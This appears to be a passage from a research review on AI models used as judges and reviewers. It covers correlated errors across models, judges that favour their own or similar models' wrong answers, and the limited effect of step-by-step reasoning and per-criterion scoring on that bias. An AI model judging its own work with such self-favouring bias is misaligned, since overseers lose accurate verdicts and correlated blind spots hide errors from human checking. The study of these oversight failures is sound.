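The third quantity could grow even if self-preference disappeared. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that. For multiple-choice questions with $m$ options, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give option $o$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the average probabilities they give the correct option. Then

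$$c_{\text{obs}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)\right],\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1},\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the models' actual agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If two fully confident models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they should agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity $\kappa$ is 0.42.

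The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend across 349 models by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

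As with undeserved votes, the total number of errors can fall while each remaining error becomes harder to catch. If an author and a reviewer each err on a share $e$ of problems, with correlation $\rho$ between their errors, both are wrong on a share $e^2+\rho e(1-e)$. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of problems, and the reviewer shares 44% of the author's errors. With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong on 3.6% of problems, but the reviewer shares 72% of the author's errors.

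Part of the measured trend may come from wrong official answers in the benchmarks. Suppose two flawless models take a test on which 10% of the official answers are wrong. Both will be marked wrong on those questions, and all their answers will be identical, so $\kappa$ will be 1. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend, but wrong official answers still could.

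Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

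This may not be favoritism, since similar models are the most likely to give wrong answers that the judge would also give. The tendency also seems to weaken in larger judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter one. It fell from 0.65 to 0.45 between the small and large Llama 3.1 judges, but was 0.65 for both Gemma judges. Larger judges may accept fewer shared mistakes because they make fewer mistakes.

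More recent studies confirm that models strongly tend to make the same errors, but they don't confirm that this tendency is still growing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. If 15 models whose errors were independent were each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

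*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from earlier research. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on how many surprises a set of questions contains.

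Shared errors also spread more easily from one model to another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to adopt another source's wrong answer the closer it already was to believing that answer. For example, suppose two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, and a model adopts 60% of the errors that match its own inclinations but 20% of other errors. The model will be misled on 6% of questions if all of an adviser's errors match its inclinations, but on only 2% if none do. A test of accuracy alone would not show which adviser makes the better reviewer.

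Similarity may also reduce what models can learn from each other. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Gains tended to be larger when the two models had made different mistakes (similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.35, after adjustment for the difference in accuracy). The labels were answers to questions, not a judge's preferences, so the result may not apply to every kind of AI-feedback training.

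### Longer reasoning

More reasoning might help if stronger judges favor their own wrong answers because they answer too quickly. Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave an immediate verdict, judges that first reasoned step by step, and judges trained to reason at length. On math and multiple-choice questions, reasoning made every model less likely to choose its own wrong answer, and long reasoning helped the most. But the long-reasoning judges were versions of the models retrained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the length of their reasoning may not be the only cause.

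Roytburg and colleagues got less encouraging results with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the averages of their figures for the same five judges, with and without this reasoning.

| Task | Votes for own worse answer | Surplus over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 37.8% → 36.9% | +2.1 → +8.5 points |
| Multiple choice | 56.3% → 60.2% | +12.8 → +2.7 points |
| Programming | 30.9% → 28.7% | +4.8 → +2.1 points |

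The undeserved vote hardly changed, but the surplus rose on math and fell on the other tasks. On multiple choice, the judges became more likely to choose a wrong answer, but their choice depended less on who had written it. Perhaps their reasoning led them to the same mistake again, and they then accepted it from any author. The two conditions used different numbers of questions, so small changes are weak evidence.

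Yang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes slightly increased bias. They report a bias of 12.4 points for the reasoning version of one large Qwen model, compared with 9.0 for the ordinary version. They emphasize much higher figures for the reasoning version on three kinds of task, up to 54 points, but these are hard to believe because they are incompatible with an overall bias of 12.4. The three kinds of task make up 86% of the questions, and each has a figure above 33 points.

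Reasoning does help with some other biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that it made a small Qwen judge more consistent when researchers introduced six kinds of distraction. With needlessly long answers, for instance, consistency rose from 74% to 83%. Developers therefore have good reason to let a judge reason before its verdict, but not to assume that this will stop it from favoring its own work, because self-preference was not one of the six.

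### Scoring one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues tested a more structured remedy on four of the most biased models. They had the judge pick the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, instead of asking which was better overall. The answer that won at least three of the five comparisons was the overall winner. The idea is that an appealing style can sway a general impression more easily than five specific decisions.

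Bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges still recognized clearly better answers about as well as before. But most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been between about 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The method also takes more computation, and the study did not test whether it made close verdicts more accurate.

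Criteria made almost no difference in Ansari and colleagues' experiment. The judges favored their own answers by 1.22 positions when they scored five criteria before ranking, and by 1.26 when they ranked without criteria. Ansari and colleagues let the judges depart from their scores when ranking, so a general impression could still decide the result. Yang and colleagues instead calculated the winner from the separate choices, which may be an important difference. A developer who wants the benefit of criteria should therefore probably calculate the winner too, although a judge can still prefer its own answer on every criterion.

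### How well people can check

Goel and colleagues argue that model errors become harder for people to find as capabilities increase, but they did not measure this. The example at the start of this section suggests that checking will at least take more work. Suppose both judges in that example vote for their own answer on 90% of the questions where it is better. About 1 in 4 of the older judge's votes for itself will then be undeserved, compared with about 1 in 11 of the newer judge's. A person checking the newer judge will have to read more votes to find each mistake, even if they never overlook one.

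Chen and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on tasks the judge does badly and on especially hard questions. This works if the developer knows where the judge is weak. On a task the judge usually gets right, its few errors may look like its correct verdicts, and a stubborn judge's verdict will not reveal them. Checking cases where models disagree also becomes less useful as their errors become more alike. In the example with an author and a reviewer, the share of the author's errors on which the reviewer is right falls from 56% to 28%.

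People may disagree about which verdicts are wrong on matters of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. They preferred the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of their votes, but their preference varied by model family. A judge that always chose the reasoning model's story would disagree with about 45% of these votes, but we couldn't tell from the votes alone which of its verdicts were wrong.

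Researchers could test whether judges' mistakes become harder for people to catch as the judges become more capable. They could give the same reviewers verdicts from several generations of judges, on questions whose answers only the researchers know, and measure what share of the wrong verdicts the reviewers catch and how long each one takes. The reviewers would have to see the judges' explanations too, since a stronger model may defend its mistakes more convincingly.
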